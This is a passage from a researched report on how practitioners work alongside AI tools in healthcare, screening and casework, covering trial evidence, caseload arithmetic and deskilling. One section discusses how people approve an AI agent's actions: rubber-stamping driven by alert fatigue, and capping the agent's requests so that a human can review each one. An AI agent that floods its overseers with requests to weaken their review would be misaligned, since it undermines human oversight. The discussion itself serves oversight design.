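Clinicians with AI Consult made 32 percent fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10 percent fewer in ordering tests, 16 percent fewer in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment. The tool prevented roughly one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The result for tests was the least certain. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it. When two physicians rated the same record, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

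These results came after a first month in which the alerts made little difference. Clinicians who could see the alerts had been trained, but about 35 to 40 percent of their visits still ended with an unresolved red alert, similar to the rate among clinicians who could not see them. Managers and respected colleagues then explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached people individually. Penda also told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed near 40 percent among those who could not.

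Treatment errors fell by only 4 percent in the first month, which could have been chance, and by 13 percent in the main period that followed. Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable by then, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. But the comparison suggests that an agency may get very little from a good tool if it only installs it and sends everyone to a training session.

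Rewarding clinicians for resolving alerts can harm patients, because some alerts are wrong. One clinician complained of getting a red result for prescribing an injection even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. If she changes the prescription to improve her score, the patient gets worse treatment even though the clinic's figures look better. Managers who track unresolved alerts should review some of them to see whether the clinician was right.

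The share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent in the AI group and stayed at 45 to 50 percent in the other group. Korom and colleagues think clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the software pointed them out. Some of the fall may instead reflect clinicians learning which details the software checked for in the notes, which became longer in the AI group. Both could have happened, since prompting clinicians to record a patient's temperature also reminds them to take it.

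The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. The difference was largest in visits with many checks, where clinicians apparently spent the extra time responding to alerts. Adding three minutes to a visit is reasonable if it prevents a serious mistake, but it also lengthens the queue.

### The 2026 randomised trial

Better records matter mainly if patients recover, so researchers followed patients in a second study at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

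Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The best estimate was therefore a 23 percent reduction in the odds of failure with the tool, but the data were also compatible with a 45 percent reduction or an 8 percent increase.

The adjusted result favours the tool, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, which matters because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly. One clinic saw 23 percent of the AI group's patients and 9 percent of the comparison group's. If treatment fails more often at such a clinic for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw figures make the tool look worse than it is.

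A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 2,000 records. The odds of a better rating were about 70 percent higher in the AI group for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

The panel then examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officers' response was justified in only 284 cases.

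At least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were therefore to advice that the panel considered sound. Ignoring good advice seems to have been a much bigger problem here than accepting bad advice, the opposite of what one would expect from automation bias. Some officers may have had unrecorded reasons for ignoring the advice, such as a medicine being out of stock. Agweyu and colleagues also added no incentives to use the tool, and the first month of the 2025 study had already shown that clinicians may disregard red alerts when nobody follows them up.

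### Why better records may not show up in patients' health

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better, even after a mistake. If AI Consult prevents 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, as the 2025 study estimated, and one in 14 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within two weeks, it would prevent about five failures per 1,000 patients. That matches the trial's best estimate, but the researchers planned the trial to detect a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 10. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

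Two weeks is also too short to see some of the benefits. If a clinician diagnoses high blood pressure, the treatment may prevent a stroke ten years later. The boy with the heart defect might have seemed fine after 14 days if Njeri had sent him home.

Records can also improve more than care does. The software let clinical officers copy parts of its advice into their notes, so the panel may partly have been grading the AI's writing. Agweyu and colleagues looked at specific decisions and found no difference in correct antibiotic use for fever or in how often officers diagnosed malnutrition in young children. An evaluator who relies on records should therefore check whether the clinician did what she wrote down.

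Whether patients seek care elsewhere may be a misleading measure of treatment quality. In the 2025 study, 12.3 percent of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9 percent of those who received inappropriate ones. A patient who expects an antibiotic for a cold may go elsewhere when a good clinician refuses. If AI Consult reduces unnecessary prescriptions, it could improve some patients' treatment while making them less satisfied.

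The trial therefore leaves open whether AI Consult makes patients healthier. A large benefit within two weeks is unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible, and the model cost only about four cents per patient.

### Dividing mammograms between one reader and two

AI Consult checks every visit and makes many of them longer. Dividing cases can save much more labour when there are many similar cases and most are normal, as in breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer, and that many programmes require two radiologists to read each one.

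The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each examination for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

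About 90 percent of examinations went to a single radiologist and the rest went to two, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Radiologists therefore did about 110 readings per 100 women (90 + 2 × 10) instead of 200. That is a 45 percent reduction, close to the 44 percent measured in the trial. A radiologist still looked at every examination, and the AI replaced only the second reader in most cases.

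AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. The number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round, is a better test of whether the division is safe. The system could raise the detection rate by finding more small cancers while missing dangerous ones.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 and 93. The rate ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher with AI, so AI-supported screening met that standard,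 but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for double reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). Even so, MASAI is much stronger evidence than the Kenyan studies that changing who checks what can safely reduce work, because it had more than ten times as many participants as the 2026 trial at Penda and its main outcome did not depend on how well anyone wrote their notes.

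Screening programmes can also use AI and keep independent readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. An examination with a high enough AI risk score went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This prevents anchoring during the first readings, but it doesn't reduce the number of readings.

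At the other extreme, some systems decide without a specialist. Sánchez cites a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which software checked for eye damage on its own. It detected 87 percent of those with eye damage and correctly cleared 91 percent of those without it. Missing about one case in eight may be acceptable if the alternative is no eye test, but less so if a specialist is available.

A benefits agency that wanted to divide its cases between software and workers would need a way to find the families the software wrongly refused, as cancer screening programs use interval cancers to find the cases they missed. A woman whose cancer was missed will usually see a doctor eventually, and a registry can link her diagnosis to the earlier screening result. A family that is wrongly refused may simply go without help, so the agency would have to have experienced workers investigate a random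 sample of the cases the software closed, starting from scratch.

### Matching the arrangement to the work

The evidence comes mostly from medicine and from short experiments, so the table gives starting points for a trial in the service itself.

| Arrangement | Cost of an error | Time pressure | Accuracy of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | Low, or easy for the client to notice and reverse | Severe, with no time to consider a case twice | At least as good as the workers, including on unusual cases |
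| Advice on request | Low to moderate, where workers usually know when they are stuck | Variable, since advice takes time only when a worker asks for it | Moderate, if workers can recognise a bad suggestion |
| Check after a written decision | High, while there is still time to change the decision | Moderate, with a few minutes to deal with an alert | High for alerts that interrupt, lower for those that workers can ignore |
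| Division of cases | Low for the cases the AI handles alone | Severe, with many similar cases | Very high on the cases it handles alone, as shown by following them up |

The conditions can conflict, as they do for child-protection hotline workers, who have little time but whose mistakes can cause serious harm. These workers could take a few seconds to record "investigate" or "do not investigate" before seeing the AI's score, and give reasons only when the score suggests the opposite. This would keep a record of their own judgment without asking them to write up every case twice.

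The same worker may also need to see the advice at different points for different decisions. The caseworker in the homelessness service could see the software's income calculation from the start, because households can catch mistakes in it. When she chooses who gets a vacant place, she should write down her choice before she sees any ranking, because she may be the only person to notice an error.

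## Saving time without raising caseloads

The most modest way to use AI in front-line work is to give it the paperwork and leave every decision to the practitioner. While a doctor talks to a patient, software records and transcribes the conversation and drafts a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Similar software summarizes a long file for the caseworker deciding the case. Practitioners don't need a way to override the software, because it doesn't propose a decision. Whether they get more time for each person depends on how much time the software saves and what their managers do with that time.

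### How much time the tools save

The largest study of note-writing tools found a fairly small saving. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, compared 1,809 clinicians who gained access to such a tool with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. Relative to their colleagues, those with access spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments, a fall of about 10 percent. Their total time in the electronic record fell by only 13.4 minutes, so some of the saving probably went into other work in the record. Their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

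Clinicians who used the tool in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes on documentation. But only 32 percent of those with access used it that often, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. At four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to have the tool, so those who chose it may have been keener and benefited more than their colleagues would. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* avoided this problem by randomly assigning 238 doctors to one of two products or to their usual way of writing notes. Rotenstein and colleagues report that one product reduced documentation time by 9.5 percent and the other did not.

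British results look much better, but the evidence behind them is weaker. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an evaluation across several NHS services, in which observers timed clinicians before and after they started using a note-writing tool. The share of a session that clinicians spent talking to, listening to or examining the patient rose from 70.0 to 86.5 percent, and appointments became 8 percent shorter. In a 30-minute appointment, the patient used to get 21 minutes of the clinician's direct attention and would now get about

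30 × 0.92 × 0.865 ≈ 24 minutes.

If this is right, patients gained about three minutes of attention even though their appointments were shorter. However, the evaluation had no comparison group, and clinicians may have behaved differently because someone was timing them.

In England, the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in schools, ran a randomised trial of ChatGPT for lesson preparation with 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools. Teachers who used ChatGPT with a guide spent about 25 fewer minutes a week on preparation, a saving of 31 percent. A panel that compared samples of the teachers' materials did not find a difference in quality.

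The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that a pilot in Swindon reduced the time social workers took to write up an assessment of an adult's care needs from 4 hours to 1.5. It also reduced the assessment conversation itself from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. The department presents both as savings but doesn't say how many social workers took part or how the times were measured. Social workers may have spent part of the longer conversation typing, and losing that time does no harm. But the conversation is also when a social worker finds out that a man who says he cooks for himself eats only toast. If she now stops after 30 minutes because the software has filled in every heading, the pilot has reduced the time she spends on judgment as well as on paperwork.

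### What workers decide while they write

Paperwork and judgment are harder to separate than these time savings suggest. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes a workshop where Danish caseworkers considered how AI might help someone who finds work for unemployed people. Nine of the 23 who voted thought an algorithm could decide alone whether to request a person's medical records, and the other 14 thought it could advise. Hardly anyone wanted an algorithm to decide the other three questions, which were about internships.

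The researchers then interviewed caseworkers and found that they have to choose the right moment to request records. One caseworker had recently met a client in a psychiatric hospital just before discharge. Doctors are still working out the diagnosis for some clients like this, and the records may not explain why the person is out of work. Other clients may take the request as a breach of trust, which makes it harder to work with them afterwards. The form takes little thought to fill in, but if software sent it automatically, the caseworker could no longer decide when to send it.

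Writing a note involves similar choices. Suppose a client tells a caseworker that her brother "sometimes" drives her to appointments. The caseworker has to decide whether to write that the client has transport, that she has none, or that she depends on a brother who works shifts. To write the third version, the caseworker has to notice that she doesn't know how the client gets to appointments when her brother is at work, and she may ask. A fluent draft that reads "Client has access to transport via family" gives her no reason to stop. She will probably approve it, since nothing in it is exactly false.

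The next reader then starts from that sentence. Flügge and colleagues describe casework as more collaborative than it looks, because a caseworker preparing for a meeting relies on notes from colleagues, doctors and others. If a colleague later has to decide whether to pay the client's taxi fares, the note about family transport will count against the client. The colleague will have made the decision herself, as the design intended, but without knowing the relevant fact.

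Workers also differ in how they use a summary that another person or a computer has prepared. Jørring (2025), in *Automatically Prepared?*, interviewed 25 front-line workers in the Danish employment services and observed them for more than 80 hours. Their systems automatically generated a representation of each client. Some workers used it to simplify their preparation, while others prepared more extensively, which made the work more complicated. A third group prepared as little as possible and searched for information during the meeting instead. An agency that assumes every worker saves ten minutes by reading a summary would be wrong about at least the second group, and may be wrong about the third, which moved its searching into time with the client.

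An agency can keep the worker's judgment in note-writing by dividing each note between her and the software. The software can draft the account of what the client said, while the worker writes two or three sentences on what she thinks matters and what she is still unsure about. She should write them before she reads the draft, for the same reason that she should choose a household before seeing a ranking. Writing them takes a few minutes, which the agency should subtract from the time it expects to save.

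### Summaries of barring referrals

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides whether to bar people from working with children or vulnerable adults. Employers refer people to it, and a triage caseworker is the first to review the evidence. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, describes a summary tool that the DBS entered in the government's public register of algorithms in October 2026. When a caseworker first opens a referral from the online portal, it includes an AI summary that cites the source document for each point. The DBS states that caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision.

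The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real ones, but has not published how accurate the summaries were. It lists undue reliance on the summaries as a risk, which it addresses through training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality checks. Software also checks that each statement in a summary follows from the passages the tool retrieved. Illingworth points out that this check cannot reveal a page the tool failed to retrieve. If a 90-page referral about a teaching assistant includes two lines about a complaint at his previous school, and the tool misses them, every sentence in the summary may still be accurate and correctly cited.

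Omissions are particularly dangerous at triage because when a caseworker closes a case that should have gone further, the children at the next school have no chance to point out the mistake. A person facing a bar does have that chance, because the DBS first sends him the information it is relying on and gives him eight weeks to respond.

In a Home Office pilot, officials with AI summaries of asylum interviews reported getting through the transcripts 23 minutes faster per case than a comparison group, a saving of 32 percent (*Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, 2025). Specialists had checked every summary beforehand and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. Nobody outside the DBS can tell whether its tool fails as often, but if it did, its caseworkers would receive about 108 faulty summaries in a month with 1,200 cases.

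The quality of asylum decisions was similar with and without the summaries, and the officials interviewed did not think the summaries had influenced them. But the pilot could not show whether officials would have caught the faulty summaries, because the specialists had already removed them. Transcripts could exceed 50 pages, and the summaries had no references to the relevant passages. The DBS's citations improve on this, at least for checking what the summary includes.

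About 16 triage caseworkers handle the DBS's 1,200 cases a month, or 75 each. If a caseworker works 21 days of seven and a half hours and does nothing else, she has about two hours for each case, which is enough to read many of the files in full. Illingworth sees the summary as a decision that the pages do not deserve a person's time, which is unfair to the DBS as long as caseworkers read the source material. If managers took the summaries as a reason to give each caseworker 150 cases a month, she would have about an hour for each, and the rule that she must read the source material would be much harder to follow.

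### How a larger caseload uses up the gain

Suppose a caseworker has 1,800 working minutes a week and 30 cases, so each case gets 60 minutes. Paperwork takes 25 of them and leaves 35 for judgment, which includes talking to the client, reading the evidence and deciding. Her agency then buys a tool that reduces paperwork to 15 minutes per case, including time to check the tool's draft. If her caseload stays the same, she has 45 minutes per case for judgment.

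If she has n cases, the time for judgment in each is

1,800 ÷ n − 15.

| Cases a week | Paperwork per case (minutes) | Judgment per case (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 30, without the tool | 25 | 35 |
| 30, with the tool | 15 | 45 |
| 33, with the tool | 15 | 39.5 |
| 36, with the tool | 15 | 35 |
| 40, with the tool | 15 | 30 |

At 36 cases the extra time for judgment is gone, and at 40 each client gets five minutes less judgment time than before the tool arrived. A manager can set a caseload of 40 through an honest mistake. Suppose drafting takes 10 of the 15 minutes and checking the other five. A manager who counts only drafting will calculate that the worker can handle 1,800 ÷ (35 + 10) = 40 cases without losing any time for judgment. The worker then has to cut five minutes from each case, and checking is the easiest thing to cut because nobody sees whether the worker did it.

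There is a good argument for raising the caseload anyway. People on a waiting list get no judgment, and at 40 cases the worker helps ten more of them each week. Her total judgment time also rises, from 1,050 minutes to 1,200. An agency with a long queue might reasonably choose 33 cases, which helps three more people and still gives everyone a little more time than before. Even 36 is defensible, because nobody gets less time than before. The argument for 40 is weaker if a rushed decision can do serious harm. The queue may also remain after every worker has taken on ten more cases, because demand for a free service tends to grow until it meets the supply, as Lipsky observed.

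### Where the saved time went

Health services have used saved time in different ways. The American clinicians in the study by Rotenstein and colleagues saw about half a patient more per week, an increase of 1.7 percent. That is much too small to suggest that managers turned all the saved time into visits. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), one of the five sites in that study, doctors who used a note-writing tool saw an extra 0.8 patients per week, according to Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*. UCSF found that their billed work rose by 5.8 percent. Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians* describes another American health system where billed work rose but the number of daily appointments did not change.

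The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* reports that British GPs in focus groups said they had mainly used the time AI saved them to rest and work less overtime. Policymakers had hoped they would use it to offer more appointments. A GP who goes home on time may well judge the next day's cases better, but the focus groups could not show this.

In the emergency department that Great Ormond Street Hospital studied, most of the saved time apparently went to seeing more patients. Staff saved 47 minutes of documentation per shift, and each saw about one more patient. The evaluation's national projection assumes that doctors can spend 80 percent of the saved time on additional patients, which would leave about nine of the 47 minutes for everything else. Seeing more patients may be the right choice in a crowded emergency department, where long waits are dangerous, but the projected benefit depends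 on doctors not giving most of the saved time to the patients already there.

Most evaluations do not track what happens to the time saved. Shand and Morris (2026), in *Ambient voice technology in health care*, found consistent evidence that note-writing tools save documentation time, but very little evidence on what that time makes possible. They argue that an evaluation should state in advance how the tool will lead to a benefit, because saved time does not automatically become better care or an extra appointment.

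The way an organisation pays for a tool can determine in advance whether the time it saves goes to extra visits. The extra visits in the five American systems brought in about $167 a month per clinician. A hospital that buys the tool expecting that income needs the extra visits. A commentary on the study, quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, warns that hospitals "risk squandering the benefits of time savings" in this way. It also suggests counting the money a hospital saves from lower clinician turnover and fewer costly mistakes.

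Saving time may not be the main benefit of note-writing tools. Earlier studies linked them to less burnout, and Rebecca Mishuris, senior author on the five-system study, told Mass General Brigham that the modest time savings were unlikely to fully explain the reduction. Clinicians in the British evaluation also reported less mental effort. If the tools help mostly because clinicians no longer have to listen and type at once, a manager who fills the saved minutes with more patients may take away relief that the time figures didn't measure.

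### Approving an AI agent's actions

People who supervise AI agents also have less time for each decision as the number of decisions grows. An agent carries out a task in many steps and may ask a person's permission before some of them. In a benefits office, it might write letters, update addresses and schedule payments while an official approves each action. If she has two hours a day for this, she can spend two minutes on each of 60 requests, but only 12 seconds on each of 600. In 12 seconds she can read a name and an amount, but she can't open the file to check whether the payment makes sense.

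Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 percent of permission requests. Like a low override rate, this figure does not show whether users checked the requests, since most may have been harmless. A long run of harmless requests also encourages people to approve without checking, as in alert fatigue.

Unlike a caseworker's colleagues, an AI agent can produce requests faster than anyone can read them, so the limit has to apply to the agent. If the caseworker needs two minutes per request and has two hours, the agent should stop after 60 requests and wait. The agency can reduce the delay by letting the agent take steps that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft letter, without asking her. She can then spend her time on decisions that are harder to undo, such as payments.

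### Commitments that protect the time

A caseload ceiling is the most direct protection. An agency can calculate it by dividing a worker's available minutes by the minutes per case it wants to protect for judgment plus those still needed for paperwork. In the example, that is 1,800 ÷ (35 + 15) = 36 cases. The agency should agree on the 35 minutes before it buys the tool, because afterwards people will have other plans for the time saved. It has to measure the 15 minutes once workers are used to the software, and again if the software changes. Some cases take far longer than others, so a ceiling that counts them all equally would favor workers with easier cases.

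A caseload ceiling does not prevent a manager from filling the spare time with meetings or new forms. A minimum review time helps if the agency treats it as a staffing rule. If the DBS decided that a referral needs 90 minutes of reading on average, it could employ enough caseworkers to allow that and keep the time free in their schedules. A timer that stops caseworkers from closing files early would be a poor substitute, because they could leave a file open while doing something else, and simple cases would take longer for no reason.

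Publishing workload figures lets people outside the agency see whether it has kept these promises. The useful figures are cases per worker, time with each client, time on paperwork (including checking), and the length of the queue, all from before and after the tool arrived. In Swindon, the number of assessments each social worker now completes would help show whether the hour no longer spent in conversation went to other clients. Queue length matters because a caseload ceiling can make the service look better for the people it sees while others wait longer.

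These commitments are based mostly on arithmetic. The trials of note-writing tools compared staff with and without the software, but did not compare services with and without a caseload ceiling. An agency introducing a tool in several offices could test the effect of a ceiling fairly cheaply. It could hold caseloads steady in a randomly chosen half of the offices and have reviewers judge the decisions without knowing which office each case came from.

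## Keeping practitioners' skill and testing whether they catch errors

A caseworker who cannot do the work herself will miss a tool's mistakes even if she has plenty of time for each case. Deskilling can happen when an experienced worker loses an ability because a tool has taken over the work that gave her practice, or when a new worker never learns it. The second is probably harder to fix, because a new worker has no earlier skill to recover.

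### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described both problems in automated industrial plants. Engineers often automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, but they leave the operators whatever tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operators also have to take over when the system fails, which requires more skill than a normal day because something unusual is happening. But they have spent months watching the machine do the routine work that used to keep them in practice. After a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator may make a beginner's mistakes, such as overshooting the target and then overcorrecting.

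Knowledge also fades, because people most easily remember what they use often. They acquire it mainly by trying things and seeing what happens, so Bainbridge thought people would retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills. Some services that use AI may be in the same position now. For example, the Allegheny hotline workers who screened out some of the faulty risk scores had learned the job before they had the tool.

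Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking people to check a computer that their employer installed because it makes better decisions than they do. A plant operator can't follow the calculation as it happens, so she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Front-line workers have an advantage over plant operators when they know facts the tool lacks, but they still need enough skill to see what those facts imply.

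### Colonoscopy with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A common measure of how well they do this is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared this rate at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it.

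Before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could explain the lower detection rate. He doubts that such experienced doctors could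 lose a skill in three months and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4 percent, even though randomised trials had found that such software raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. Either the doctors had come to look much less carefully even with the AI on, or busier days and different patients had lowered the rate in all examinations. The study can't separate these explanations, which is another reason for caution.

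A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill among 13 doctors over 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least five millimetres.

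| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. They also seemed to do better afterwards than before, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors did the examinations. The three who had found polyps least often at the start did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so the trial rules out a large lasting loss but not a modest one.

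Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI before the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The fall among the Polish doctors may therefore reflect a habit of relying on the AI that wears off once it is gone, which would fit Osmani's suggestion. If so, lasting damage is less of a concern, but a service that uses its tool all year could still have problems on a day when the network fails. Sánchez searched for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found only the Polish study, so research on other kinds of clinical work offers little help.

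### Learning a new skill with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people acquiring a skill is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a software library they had never used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

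The programmers who had used AI scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17 percent. They were not significantly faster either, partly because some spent several minutes writing questions to the AI. The gap was largest in debugging, or finding what is wrong with a piece of code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors, and fixing them probably taught them how to debug. This result is awkward for oversight because the skill an AI supervisor needs most is finding faults in the AI's work.

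How people used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. The four programmers who had it write all the code averaged 39 percent, and the four who repeatedly asked it to find or check errors averaged 24 percent. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 percent. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the answer averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have preferred to ask more questions. The experiment also lasted about an hour, and the researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible.

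Longer and larger experiments found similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials by Liu and colleagues in which 1,222 people did better with AI help but worse afterwards without it. The decline was mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In a separate 120-person experiment, those who studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

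But a tool can also teach. AI Consult may have done so at Penda, where first red alerts became less common. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study of colonoscopy in which unassisted detection held steady after AI arrived, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Three years of ordinary practice might have produced the same improvement. A reasonable reading of the evidence is that people learn from a tool that comments on their work but learn little from one that does it for them.

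### Why output figures hide the loss

An agency that watches only how many cases its workers complete may not notice that they are losing skill. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, built a mathematical model of a worker whose AI use raises her output at once but gradually reduces her skill. In the simplest version, where the AI helps everyone equally, her output is

S + αu − γu²,

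where S is her skill, u is how heavily she uses the AI, α is the benefit of using it, and γ reflects the fact that people delegate the easiest tasks first. Over time, her skill settles at her full potential multiplied by 1 − u. If u is 0.2, for example, she ends up with 80 percent of the skill she could have had.

Suppose α is 0.9, γ is 0.375, and her full skill is 1, so she produced 1 unit of work before the AI arrived. At first her output rises to 1 + 0.18 − 0.015 = 1.165. Once her skill has fallen to 0.8, her output is 0.8 + 0.18 − 0.015 = 0.965, which is less than she produced without AI. At Caosun and Aral's illustrative rate of skill loss, her output takes nearly six years to drop below its old level, so a manager who moves on after three years would see only a gain.

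Even someone who foresees the decline may accept it, because the gains come first. Caosun and Aral call it the augmentation trap when AI leaves a worker worse off over her career than she would have been without it. This can happen when a manager decides how much she uses AI but doesn't bear the consequences of her lost skill. In one of their examples, a manager with a three-year horizon chooses nearly twice as much AI use as a worker planning a ten-year career would choose. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the argument to whole organisations, where savings on wages look just as good whether or not new staff are still learning the job.

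The model assumes that using AI always reduces skill, so it can't describe a tool that teaches. Its numbers are illustrative and don't measure how fast skill is declining in any real workforce. The model is still a good argument for testing unassisted skill directly, because a service's ordinary performance figures would look healthy for years whether or not skill was declining.

### Ways to keep workers in practice

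The skills worth protecting are the ones a caseworker needs to notice mistakes that nobody else would catch. An agency can accept that she may get slower at other tasks, such as arithmetic that software does correctly.

Bainbridge's main remedy was regular practice, with operators either controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or using a simulator. Caseworkers could similarly handle one case in ten without the tool, which would give up about a tenth of the time it saves. The Polish study suggests this may not be enough. Those doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, and their unassisted detection rate still fell. If the AI was responsible, working without it part of the time did not preserve their skill. An agency that schedules unassisted sessions should therefore check how well people do in them.

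Workers who decide before seeing the AI's advice get practice on every case, although this takes longer. Caosun and Aral expect deciding first to preserve skill, but the experiments on it measured people's accuracy at the time and did not test them without AI months later. The programmers who wrote their own code and asked only about concepts offer some indirect support for this expectation.

Under rotation, workers alternate between checking the tool's results and handling whole cases without it for weeks at a time. The Norwegian doctors followed a similar pattern and showed no clear loss of skill after the AI was gone, though the trial had no comparison group that kept using it. Workers who switch back may need time to catch up. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

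Practice also teaches little if people never find out whether they were right. A caseworker who turns down a family's request for help may never hear what happened to them. Her agency could tell her each month how a few of her cases turned out, including some where she agreed with the tool. A sensible decision sometimes ends badly, so an experienced colleague should go through the cases with her and ask what she could have known at the time. Bainbridge's account of how operators learn supports this kind of feedback, but it comes from industrial control, and the effect on caseworkers is untested.

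New workers often gain the most from AI, as the least experienced tutors did with Tutor CoPilot, but they also have the most left to learn. Caosun and Aral recommend that people learn the whole job before getting the tool. A gentler option is to give beginners hints at first and full answers later, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that people who asked for hints lost less.

### Seeding errors on purpose

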